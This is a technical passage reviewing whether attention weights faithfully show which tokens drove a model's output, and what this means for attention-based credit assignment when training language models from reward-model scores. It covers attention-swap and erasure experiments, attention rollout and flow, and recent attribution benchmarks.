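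This may help explain why ABC did best on film reviews. That task's reward has a natural zero, so good and bad reviews tended to fall on opposite sides of it.

A simple precaution would be to score several responses to each prompt and subtract their average before splitting the reward. Both endings in the example would then score zero, so neither would gain an advantage. Above-average responses would score positive and below-average ones negative, so ABC would usually favor the better of two responses on opposite sides of the average. It could still misjudge two above-average responses. Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of human demonstrations to zero, which helps less because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

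### What a value network and λ change

PPO subtracts a value network's prediction from the observed return, but this doesn't remove the distortion, because a prediction that depends only on the text so far shifts the advantages of all possible next tokens equally. In the two-ending example, a network trained on ABC's rewards would predict 2.4. If it predicted the original score of 4 instead, the advantages would be −2.8 and −0.4. In both cases, the exclamation mark's advantage is higher by 2.4.

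ABC thus differs from multiplying the ordinary advantages by an attention weight. Shi and colleagues note that weighting the policy loss this way leaves the value network's target unchanged. ABC changes the target from the average score to the average of $R\,m_t$.

The trace parameter $\lambda$ controls how much later prediction errors count towards an earlier token's advantage. If the value network predicted ABC's reward-to-go perfectly, those later errors would average to zero, so changing $\lambda$ would affect only the noise in the update and not its average. $\lambda$ makes no difference for the last token of a response, because no errors come later.

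Early in training, $\lambda$ matters a good deal. If the value network still predicts zero everywhere, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat A_t=R\sum_{k\ge0}\lambda^k\alpha_{t+k}$$

With $\lambda=0.95$, attention 20 tokens later counts for about a third as much as attention on the current token. A token's credit therefore depends mostly on nearby attention, and even the first token's credit can now be distorted. But early tokens also get a much stronger signal. In a 100-token response, splitting the reward evenly gives the first token an advantage of about $0.20R$, more than 30 times what it gets from the sparse reward.

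### Why faithful shares would not solve the problem

A more faithful attribution would not necessarily prevent these errors, because they come from using the finished response to assign credit to earlier tokens. SCAR does this too. In the earlier toy example, "Not good" scored −1.5 and "Not bad" scored 1. If "bad" on its own scores −2, the exact Shapley values and RED's credits for the last word are as follows.

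| | "Not good" | "Not bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the last word | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| RED's credit for the last word | −1 | 1.5 |

A policy trained on the Shapley rewards would learn to write "good" after "Not", which leads to the worse review. The reward for "Not" corrects for this, since it is −2 before "good" and 1.25 before "bad", but reward-to-go at the last word doesn't include it. Cao and colleagues keep 20% of the score at the end in two of their three tasks. This would reduce the last-word rewards to 0.1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", which still favours "good".

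RED gets this choice right because its potential, the reward model's score for the text so far, is a function of the current state. In language generation the state includes all the previous text, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies once we set the terminal potential to zero. This holds even though Li and colleagues describe their rewards as non-Markovian because they depend on the previous text as well as the new token. RED subtracts the same prefix score, −0.5, from the final score of either review, so the gap of 2.5 between them remains.

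RED's guarantee does not require faithfulness either. Even if the reward model's score for an unfinished sentence were meaningless, subtracting it would leave the ranking of the next tokens unchanged. Attention could have the same guarantee if developers computed a potential from the attention over the text so far and rewarded the policy for changes in it. But this method would no longer split the final score according to the attention weights computed with it.

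## What happens when attention weights are swapped

Unlike the optimality proof, experiments on trained models can give evidence of whether attention shows what drove the score. The most direct experiment is the attention swap, in which a researcher replaces the attention weights, leaves the rest of the model alone and checks whether the output changes. If the score stays the same when the weight is on quite different words, the original weights were only one of many ways to divide attention that are compatible with that score.

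### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) ran the best-known swaps, on recurrent networks, in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text forwards and backwards and produces one vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the hidden states, and an output layer turned that average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven binary classification tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news articles and diagnoses from hospital discharge notes. They also trained them to answer questions about news stories and short synthetic puzzles, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

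In its first test of swapped weights, "Attention is not Explanation" shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the output. It measured the change by total variation distance, which with two classes is the change in the probability of either one. The model gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and a reader of the attention map would have attributed this to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, many predictions barely changed even when a single word had held most of the attention.

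The second experiment searched for the most different weights that left the output nearly unchanged, within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two attention patterns by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha')=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha'\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\alpha+\alpha')$$

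The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two attention patterns is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no overlap. Moving from a 90–10 split between two words to a 10–90 split gives 0.37. The search often found patterns whose divergence from the original was close to the 0.69 maximum. For the negative review, it found one that put more weight on "was" than on "waste", and the prediction was still 0.01.

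The main exception was the diabetes task. For discharge notes labeled as diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes were nearly conclusive, so the model had to attend to them.

### Why the prediction often survives

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, give a simple explanation. The output layer is linear and the attention weights add up to 1, so the model's raw output can be rewritten as

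$$w\cdot\sum_i\alpha_ih_i+b=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at word $i$. The term in brackets is the output the model would give if all the attention were on that word. Suppose it is −4.6 at both "waste" and "was", which corresponds to a probability of 0.01. Any split of the attention between them then gives −4.6 as well. This can easily happen, because the LSTM has read the whole review by the time the attention layer averages anything, so even the state at "was" can contain the conclusion that the review is negative.

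Tutek and Šnajder checked how common this is by computing the prediction from each word's state separately. In correctly classified texts, the average probability from a single state was 0.71 on short film-review sentences and 0.89 on news articles, where 0.5 would be neutral. Many ordinary words therefore led to much the same prediction as the whole text.

The swap shows that the model could have drawn its prediction from several positions, so the position with the most weight need not be the one the prediction came from. It does not show that "waste" was unimportant, because the swap leaves all the hidden states unchanged, and the word may well be why the state at "was" is so negative.

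This is a problem for ABC, which assigns credit to tokens according to their attention weights. Suppose swapping the weights on "The" and "berra" left the reward model's score for "The capital is Canberra" at 2. ABC would now give "The" a reward of 1.13 and "berra" 0.15, instead of the reverse. The reward-to-go at "Can" would fall from 1.54 to 0.57. If nothing changed for the Sydney response, the advantage of "Can" would fall from 0.90 to 0.51. The policy would still move towards Canberra, but more slowly, even though the reward model's scores for both responses had not changed.

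### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that Jain and Wallace set the attention weights by hand, even though training fits the attention layer together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace also chose new weights for each text separately, so they did not show that any single model would produce all of them. An average IMDb film review has 179 words and the classifier has only one output, so it is unsurprising that they could find different weights that barely changed the output.

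Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people use attention as one explanation among several possible ones, so the existence of another doesn't make it false. This point is less helpful to ABC than to someone who wants to understand a prediction. That person can accept two explanations of the same score, but ABC has to divide the reward in one way, and a different division gives the policy a different update.

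They also complained that the experiments lacked baselines. Nobody can say whether a JSD of 0.6 is large without knowing how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. They ran four tests of their own, using the same kind of LSTM on the binary tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the models needed learned attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight and comparing their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall. On the two news tasks, the scores hardly fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The researchers dropped these tasks from the later tests, since learned weights can't explain much if the model does almost as well without them.

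They also retrained the standard model with eight random seeds. Attention was surprisingly stable across seeds on the short film-review sentences. It varied a lot on discharge notes without a diabetes label, which made it seem less remarkable that Jain and Wallace had found attention patterns there that were far from the original model's.

The third test moved the LSTM's attention weights into a simpler model that processes each word independently of its neighbours. The weights stayed fixed while the simpler model learned everything else. The last row of the table uses weights from the fourth test.

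| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
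| Simple model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

This is the result most favourable to ABC, which also uses one model's attention to train another. The LSTM's weights did better than equal weights on every task, and better than the weights the simple model learned, so they must contain information about the words that is useful outside the LSTM. Some of that information may reflect the LSTM's prediction, because it processed the whole text before assigning the weights, but a credit signal could benefit from that too. The gains over equal weights were small on the short film reviews and very large on the diabetes task, where a few words can determine the label.

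For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while moving its attention away from the first model's:

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the new model, $b$ is the original, TVD is the total variation distance, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss pushes the attention patterns apart. The new model uses one set of parameters for every text, so the test avoids the objection to choosing weights separately for each text.

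Models could still learn very different attention while making similar predictions. On IMDb, one adversarial model's attention had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original's, but its predictions differed by only 0.014. Its F1 score was 0.906, slightly above the original's. When training pushed harder for different attention, the JSD reached 0.615 and the F1 score was 0.905. Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that text-by-text searches had made this look considerably easier than it is. With $\lambda=0$, the new model only had to copy the predictions, and it learned much the same attention as the original, with a JSD of just 0.043 on IMDb.

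Tutek and Šnajder caution that a model that must reproduce another's predictions, including its mistakes, may have to learn the same patterns in the data, which would make its attention similar too. The low JSD at $\lambda=0$ may therefore overstate how similar attention would be in two independently trained models.

The last row of the table is worrying for credit assignment because the IMDb adversary classified reviews as well as the original model did, but its attention was a much worse guide for the simple model than equal weights were. If two reward models differed in this way, a developer could not tell from their accuracy on held-out preferences which one had useful attention. ABC would assign nearly the same total reward with either, but could do worse than a uniform split with one of them. This is possible, but the result doesn't show that it is likely, since an ordinary developer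 would not train a reward model against another model's attention. A later section considers models deliberately trained to mislead.

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that adversarial attention exists for some tasks, and they concede that this should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful account of a prediction.

### Swaps in translation

A classifier with only two possible answers may be unusually likely to keep its answer when its attention weights are swapped. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tried swaps on a German-to-English translation model, again an LSTM, which chooses each word from a vocabulary of 50,000. For each word of the translation, they changed the attention over the German sentence at that step only and checked whether the model still chose the same word.

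At least one of three changes to the attention weights (shuffling them, making them equal, or removing the largest) preserved the output for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words. Both figures are lower bounds, since a more thorough search might have found other patterns that worked. The end-of-sentence token stayed the same 94% of the time, probably because the network encodes the translation's length outside the attention weights.

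Attention was still fairly informative when the output depended on a particular source word, but much less so when it depended on grammar or length. When the researchers set all the weights to zero, the model still produced only 9% of function words and no content words. When they kept only the German position with the largest weight, it still produced 83% of content words.

Attention might similarly be a better guide to a reward score when the score depends on one name than when it depends on tone or organisation. The translation test was also lenient in counting a word as preserved if it remained the model's top choice, even if its probability had fallen sharply, whereas any change in a reward score would be visible.

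### Making the weights matter more

If swaps succeed because every hidden state contains the conclusion, one remedy is to keep each state closer to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways of doing this. One adds a penalty on the average squared distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of the word at that position:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{tying}}=\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

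Another trains the network to fill in masked words alongside its main task. The table shows how many F1 points, on a 100-point scale, each model lost when the researchers shuffled its attention weights.

| Model | Short film reviews | Hockey or baseball posts | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 5.0 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| One-layer LSTM with the penalty | 18.0 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Three-layer LSTM | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

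With its normal attention, the penalised model scored within about a point of the ordinary one, so making predictions depend on the weights had little effect on accuracy. This is encouraging for using attention to assign credit, since a developer could add a similar penalty when training a reward model. But a bigger loss after shuffling shows only that the weights matter more to the prediction, not that they fall on the right words, and Tutek and Šnajder say that their method is by no means foolproof.

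By contrast, shuffling had almost no effect with three layers (last row). The researchers call these runs preliminary, but their explanation predicts this pattern. More layers give each state more opportunity to absorb the rest of the text, and chat reward models have many more than three.

### Does it matter that the swapped pattern is unnatural?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a transformer's attention head turns $T$ weights into an output that depends on at most $d_v$ independent numbers, where $d_v$ is the length of its value vectors. If $T$ is greater than $d_v+1$, infinitely many valid attention patterns generally give exactly the same output. For a 500-token text and value vectors of length 128, the weights can move in at least 371 independent directions without affecting the rest of the model. The weights can vary even more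 if only the final score has to stay the same.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, reply that a swapped pattern should count only if the model's queries and keys could produce it. These vectors are too short to produce every possible table of weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention is closer to unique than the earlier proof suggests, though still not unique. Their restriction may not help ABC much, because it applies to the whole table, which has a row for every position, while ABC reads only one row. Suitable queries and keys can produce any single row of positive weights.

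ABC always assigns credit using the weights that the reward model actually computed, so a swapped pattern that never arises has no effect on credit. The swaps still matter for ABC, even if the patterns are unnatural, because they show what the reward model's training leaves undetermined. The training loss depends only on scores, so it doesn't directly penalise differences in attention that leave the scores unchanged. Real attention patterns could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to quality, as in the earlier example of the full stop and the exclamation mark.

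A developer can measure whether token rewards differ between training runs without constructing any artificial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with random seeds would carry over directly. The developer would train the reward model several times on the same preferences, with a different seed each time, and compare the token rewards. If each token's share of the reward is similar across runs, the existence of strange alternative weights is not much of a practical concern. If the shares vary, some of the credit is due to chance in training.

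Brunner and colleagues also propose a partial correction called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the attention pattern that has no effect on the head's output. They tried it on BERT, a language model with 12 layers. Effective and raw attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, the length of BERT's value vectors, but the correlation between them fell as texts got longer. Raw attention had a sharp peak on punctuation in the last few layers, which effective attention did not. This may be relevant to ABC's large reward for a full stop in Cao and colleagues' example, although BERT is not a reward model.

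Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so ABC could not use them without giving up its fixed total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that is unique, non-negative and adds up to 1. With this version, two attention patterns that produce the same head output would give each token the same credit. It would not help when several positions contain the same conclusion about the response, because the model does read that conclusion from whichever positions get the weight.

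### Swaps inside large language models

Recent experiments on large transformers often avoid unnatural attention patterns by copying attention from one run into another. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that they normally answered correctly, then added a persuasive passage that led them to choose a wrong option. In Llama-3, the effect depended largely on a single attention head in layer 17. Copying only that head's attention weights from the run without the passage, while keeping the value vectors from the persuaded run, raised the probability of the correct option by 42.1 percentage points on average. Copying the head's entire output raised it by 47.3 points, so copying the weights alone produced almost nine-tenths of that increase.

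Tutek and Šnajder's formula is consistent with both this result and Jain and Wallace's, although the two seem to conflict. The head copies whichever option it attends to, and the positions of the four options contain different answers, so changing the weights changes what it copies. In the LSTM classifiers, most positions contained the same answer, so it made little difference which one the attention layer used.

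Sun and colleagues' result shows that attention can be a cause of a large model's output, at least on questions where persuasion had already changed the answer. It gives little support to ABC's particular method, which averages attention over the heads in the last layer. The decisive heads were in the middle layers. Most other heads had almost no effect, so ABC's average could hide one important head among many unimportant ones.

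Even when a head determines the output, its attention weights show only where it reads. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tested this in transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. The inputs contained records linking one item to another, and the test used two runs with different content at the same position. When the researchers copied the attention pattern from the first run into the second, the model usually read from the copied position and returned the second run's content. This happened in 77.8% of cases in one model and 71.1% in another. A reward model could likewise give the same attention weight to a correct name and a wrong one in the same position, and only the value vectors would show which of them raised the score.

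Smaller changes to attention can have little effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) pushed attention towards function words and punctuation in every layer and head. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the effects in two other models were mixed or slightly harmful. Attention on these words rose by 16–24%, which in one model was an increase from only 0.0113 to 0.0131 per position. Because the shift was so small and some models were tested with only a few random seeds, this is weak evidence that attention doesn't matter.

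Some heads' attention weights barely change with the text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) identified the heads whose attention weights varied least between inputs and replaced those weights with a fixed average pattern. Doing this to 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, without retraining, lowered average accuracy on five tasks by only 0.37 percentage points. Replacing a quarter of the heads in a small model of 124 million parameters after training did more damage, raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 8.2%. The increase was only about 0.8% when they made the change halfway through training and the model could adapt.

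A head with a fixed attention pattern can still be useful to the model, because it mixes the value vectors of the current text. But its attention weights don't show which words mattered in a particular response. If ABC's average included such heads, they would add much the same division of credit by position to every response of a given length. The heads that were easiest to replace in the small model were mostly in earlier layers, so the last layer of a reward model may contain few of them.

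## What happens when attended tokens are erased, and whether attention agrees with other attributions

An attention swap changes how much the model draws on each token but keeps all the tokens. An erasure test removes a token, or the attention weight on it, and measures how much the output changes. If ABC assigns 56% of the reward to "berra", erasing "berra" should remove much of the response's score.

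### Scoring an erasure

Suppose a reward model scores the review "A moving film." at 4. The attention weights rank the full stop first, as in the example that Cao and colleagues used against ABC, followed by "moving", "film" and "A". A rival method ranks "moving" first, then "film", the full stop and "A". Erasing the tokens in each order might give these scores:

| Tokens erased | Attention's order | Rival's order |
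|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness is the drop in score after erasing the top-ranked tokens. Erasing only the top token gives 0.2 for attention and 3.0 for the rival. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls short when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, so lower is better. If the full stop alone scores 0.1 and "moving" alone scores 3.4, the shortfalls from 4 are 3.9 and 0.6. A deletion curve plots the whole column, and a lower average height means that the ranking placed the important tokens earlier. The average is 1.7 for attention and about 0.9 for the rival. An insertion curve starts from an erased text and restores tokens in ranked order, so higher is better.

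All these measures use only the order of the tokens, whereas ABC divides the reward in proportion to the weights. A set of weights could therefore do well on every measure and still divide the reward badly. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use a stricter measure called the linear datamodeling score. They erase many random sets of tokens, add up the attribution scores of the tokens that remain, and check how well the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the actual outputs. This measure is more relevant to splitting a reward because it tests whether the shares can be added.

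### How much attention must go before a decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) erased attention weights without changing the text. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the layer that makes the decision. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, erasing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the document's vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews. The main model attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they tested the sentence weights.

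Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. In most of the exceptions the two weights were close to equal, so attention carried some information. But erasing the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9–14% of documents, although the model typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the decision.

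They then erased attention weights in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by the attention weights themselves, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of the two. They built 16 models with an encoder, the component that mixes context into each word's vector. In all 16, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. Ranking by the product often took slightly fewer erasures still.

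In recurrent models that attend to all the words at once, a large fraction of the words often had to be removed before the decision changed, whichever ranking set the order. Removing the few large weights could leave the decision unchanged and dependent on hundreds of tiny ones. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder combined each word only with its neighbours, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients or better. Tutek and Šnajder's explanation of attention swaps predicts this pattern, since a recurrent encoder can copy the conclusion into almost every position.

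A reward model outputs a score, so a fall from 2 to 1.5 would matter to training even though no decision flips. The late flips are therefore less damaging for ABC than they look. The comparison of rankings is more worrying because an equally simple signal found the influential positions more efficiently, though none of the models tested was a transformer.

### Correlations with gradients and leave-one-out

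Besides swapping attention weights, Jain and Wallace ranked all the words in each text by attention, by the gradient of the output with respect to each word (holding attention fixed), and by leave-one-out, the change in output when they removed the word. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.3 means the rankings agree on 65% of pairs. The table shows averages, with a range where the two classes differ. The last column is for a model that processes each word without its context.

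| Task | Gradients, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradients, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

With an LSTM, attention agreed only weakly with gradients or leave-one-out. One possible explanation is that most words in a long text hardly matter, so their order is close to random, which lowers $\tau$. Jain and Wallace accept that this may contribute, but argue that the same noise should have lowered the other correlations too, yet gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Attention may still give the most weight to the right few words and disagree only about the rest. That would be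 good enough for ABC when attention is concentrated, because most of the reward then goes to those few words.

### Why transformers make this harder

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, measured the change in the probability of the right answer, and correlated these changes with the attention weights at the position that feeds the classifier. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer. It fell to 0.10 in the second and slightly below zero in the third and fourth, then rose to 0.29 in the last, the layer ABC uses.

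Only the first layer attends to representations of single words. In later layers, each position also contains information from other words, so a high weight on "cabinets" may reflect information about "key". Abnar and Zuidema also found that the weights above the third layer were nearly uniform.

A second problem concerns the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

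$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. A token's contribution depends on the length of $\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)$. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 6 contributes 0.6.

In BERT, attention weight and vector length tended to cancel out for the tokens with the most conspicuous weights. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for the marker that separates two passages and −0.25 for commas and full stops, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors, but the weights showed no relation to word frequency. A large weight on a full stop may therefore move very little information, as with the attention sinks discussed in the next section.

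### Repairing the weights

Abnar and Zuidema's first repair, attention rollout, traces attention back through all the layers. A transformer layer adds its attention output to the vector already at each position, so rollout treats half of the new vector as old content and half as attention. With $W_\ell$ for layer $\ell$'s attention weights, averaged over heads, and $I$ for the identity matrix,

$$A_\ell=\tfrac12W_\ell+\tfrac12I,\qquad \tilde A=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

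The last row of $\tilde A$ gives each input token's share. For example, suppose a two-layer model reads only "Can" and "berra". The final position gives 0.1 of its attention to "Can" and 0.9 to itself in the last layer, and 0.8 to "Can" and 0.2 to itself in the first. Averaging with the identity turns these rows into (0.05, 0.95) and (0.4, 0.6). The share of "Can" is then $0.05+0.95\times0.4=0.43$, compared with 0.1 under raw last-layer attention.

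Attention flow, their other repair, treats the adjusted weights as pipe capacities and finds the most that could flow between the output and each token. The narrowest pipe limits each path, so "Can" gets $0.05+0.4=0.45$ and "berra" gets 0.6. The computation grows with the square of the number of layers and the fourth power of the number of tokens. By that measure, flow would take about eight million times as much computation as rollout for a 500-token response in a 32-layer reward model.

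Both repairs raised the last-layer correlation in the verb task from 0.29 to about 0.7. With a sentiment model, the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The verb task depends on one identifiable word and sentiment usually doesn't, so the sentiment result may be closer to what a reward model would show.

Rollout is also biased in models that process text from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Suppose there are two positions and the second gives half its attention to the first in every layer. The second then keeps three-quarters of its share per layer, and after 32 layers the first token has 99.99% of the total. Abnar and Zuidema point out this bias and recommend correcting for how many positions each token can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on generative models and found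 large artefacts. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect.

The half-and-half assumption is also doubtful. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended the earlier analysis to the whole attention block in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, and found that mixing between tokens affects the vectors less than researchers had assumed. If this also holds in reward models, last-layer positions represent their own tokens better than rollout suggests, which would help ABC.

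Another limitation of rollout is that it produces the same map whichever output it is supposed to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. In a reward model, reversing the sign of the scoring head would reverse the ranking of responses without changing the rollout or the raw attention weights.

Multiplying attention by a gradient brings the score back in. For one head whose output at the last position is $z$, the contribution of token $t$ is

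$$c_t=\alpha_t\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial\alpha_t}=\alpha_t\,v_t^{\top}\frac{\partial R}{\partial z}$$

This is Serrano and Smith's product ranking applied to the reward score. It depends on the value vector's length and direction, and the direction can make it negative. The insult in "The capital is Canberra, you idiot" had 40% of the attention, so a gradient of −2 there would give it 0.4 × −2 = −0.8, instead of the 0.4 it gets from ABC. In the last layer this takes little compute, since the backward pass covers only the steps between that layer's attention and the score. It still doesn't show which word supplied the information stored at a position.

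Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, build a similar method for large language models. They sum the products over several layers and set negative contributions to zero. Removing negative contributions is reasonable for highlighting evidence, but a credit signal could then no longer penalise the insult.

### Attention in recent comparisons

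In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) include the last token's attention in the last layer as a baseline, which is very close to ABC's signal. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three tasks, which were completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage, and naming the sentiment of IMDb reviews. Each figure in the table is the area under the curve when the model keeps only the top-ranked tokens, minus the area when those tokens are removed, so higher is better.

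| Method | Facts | Passages | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

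This is the best result for raw attention in the recent literature covered here. Raw attention came second on two of the three tasks, and rollout, which is supposed to improve on it, did worse on all three. Input times gradient, which *Grad2Reward* applies to a judge model, was barely better than a random order on IMDb. A developer who replaced ABC with a low-compute gradient method on principle could therefore end up with less faithful credit. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many points, did about as well as attention but needs many backward passes.

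Attention also missed much of what mattered to the predictions on IMDb. Erasing words in random order left the right answer with an average probability of 84.4%, and erasing them in order of last-layer attention lowered this only to 79.7%. Erasing them in the order given by the new method, which takes one forward and one backward pass, lowered it to 69.3%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the reliability of attention varies between models. Averaging the weights over all heads gave quite poor attributions for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Their method, AT2, keeps the heads separate and learns how far to trust each one:

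$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a^{(\ell,h)}_i$$

where $a^{(\ell,h)}_i$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $i$. To fit the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they erased random tokens from 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and chose the values that best predicted the effects. This costs about as much as 64,000 forward passes, but only once. Afterwards, attributing a new text takes less than half the time of a forward pass. AT2 did about as well as methods that erase tokens dozens of times for every new text, even on Phi-3.5-mini.

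So the attention weights contained much of the information needed to predict the effect of erasure, but a plain average over heads, like ABC's, had obscured it. The same procedure would work on a reward model, with the score in place of the probability of a text, and a developer would need to repeat it only after retraining the model.

Other comparisons include rollout but not raw attention, and they contradict each other. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a science question, then measured how much more attribution fell on the passage than on the story. Rollout came last of ten methods on all four language models, scoring −0.39 to −0.52, while the paper's own method, HETA, scored 4.25 to 5.10. These figures are hard to interpret because the attributions for each text are supposed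 to add up to 1, which would make 1 the highest possible score. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also labelled the relevant words, so the test partly measures how plausible an attribution is according to those models' labels.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, compared rollout and HETA on six benchmarks using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They scored each method by insertion and deletion, once for image tokens alone and once for images and text together. Rollout beat HETA in 11 of the 12 insertion comparisons. On deletion, rollout won all six comparisons on images alone, but HETA won five of the six on images and text together. FlowTracer, whose credits improved the training of reasoning models, was roughly level with rollout on insertion and somewhat better on deletion when ranking images and text together. Several other methods were more faithful than either,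 which fits the view that credit can be useful without being the best explanation.

Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Pramanik and colleagues also use two "soft" tests, which keep or remove each token at random with a probability based on its attribution score. On the soft comprehensiveness test with GPT-J, rollout scored 0.41 on one dataset, compared with 10.3 for HETA, but on another dataset it scored 1.91 and came second to HETA. Huang and Chan show that such tests can favour methods with larger average scores, because the scores affect how many words the test keeps. Attention weights over a 100-token text average 0.01. Without rescaling, the sufficiency version of the test would keep about one word, and almost any method with larger scores would look better. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same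 expected number of words. After the correction, no method was best at sufficiency.

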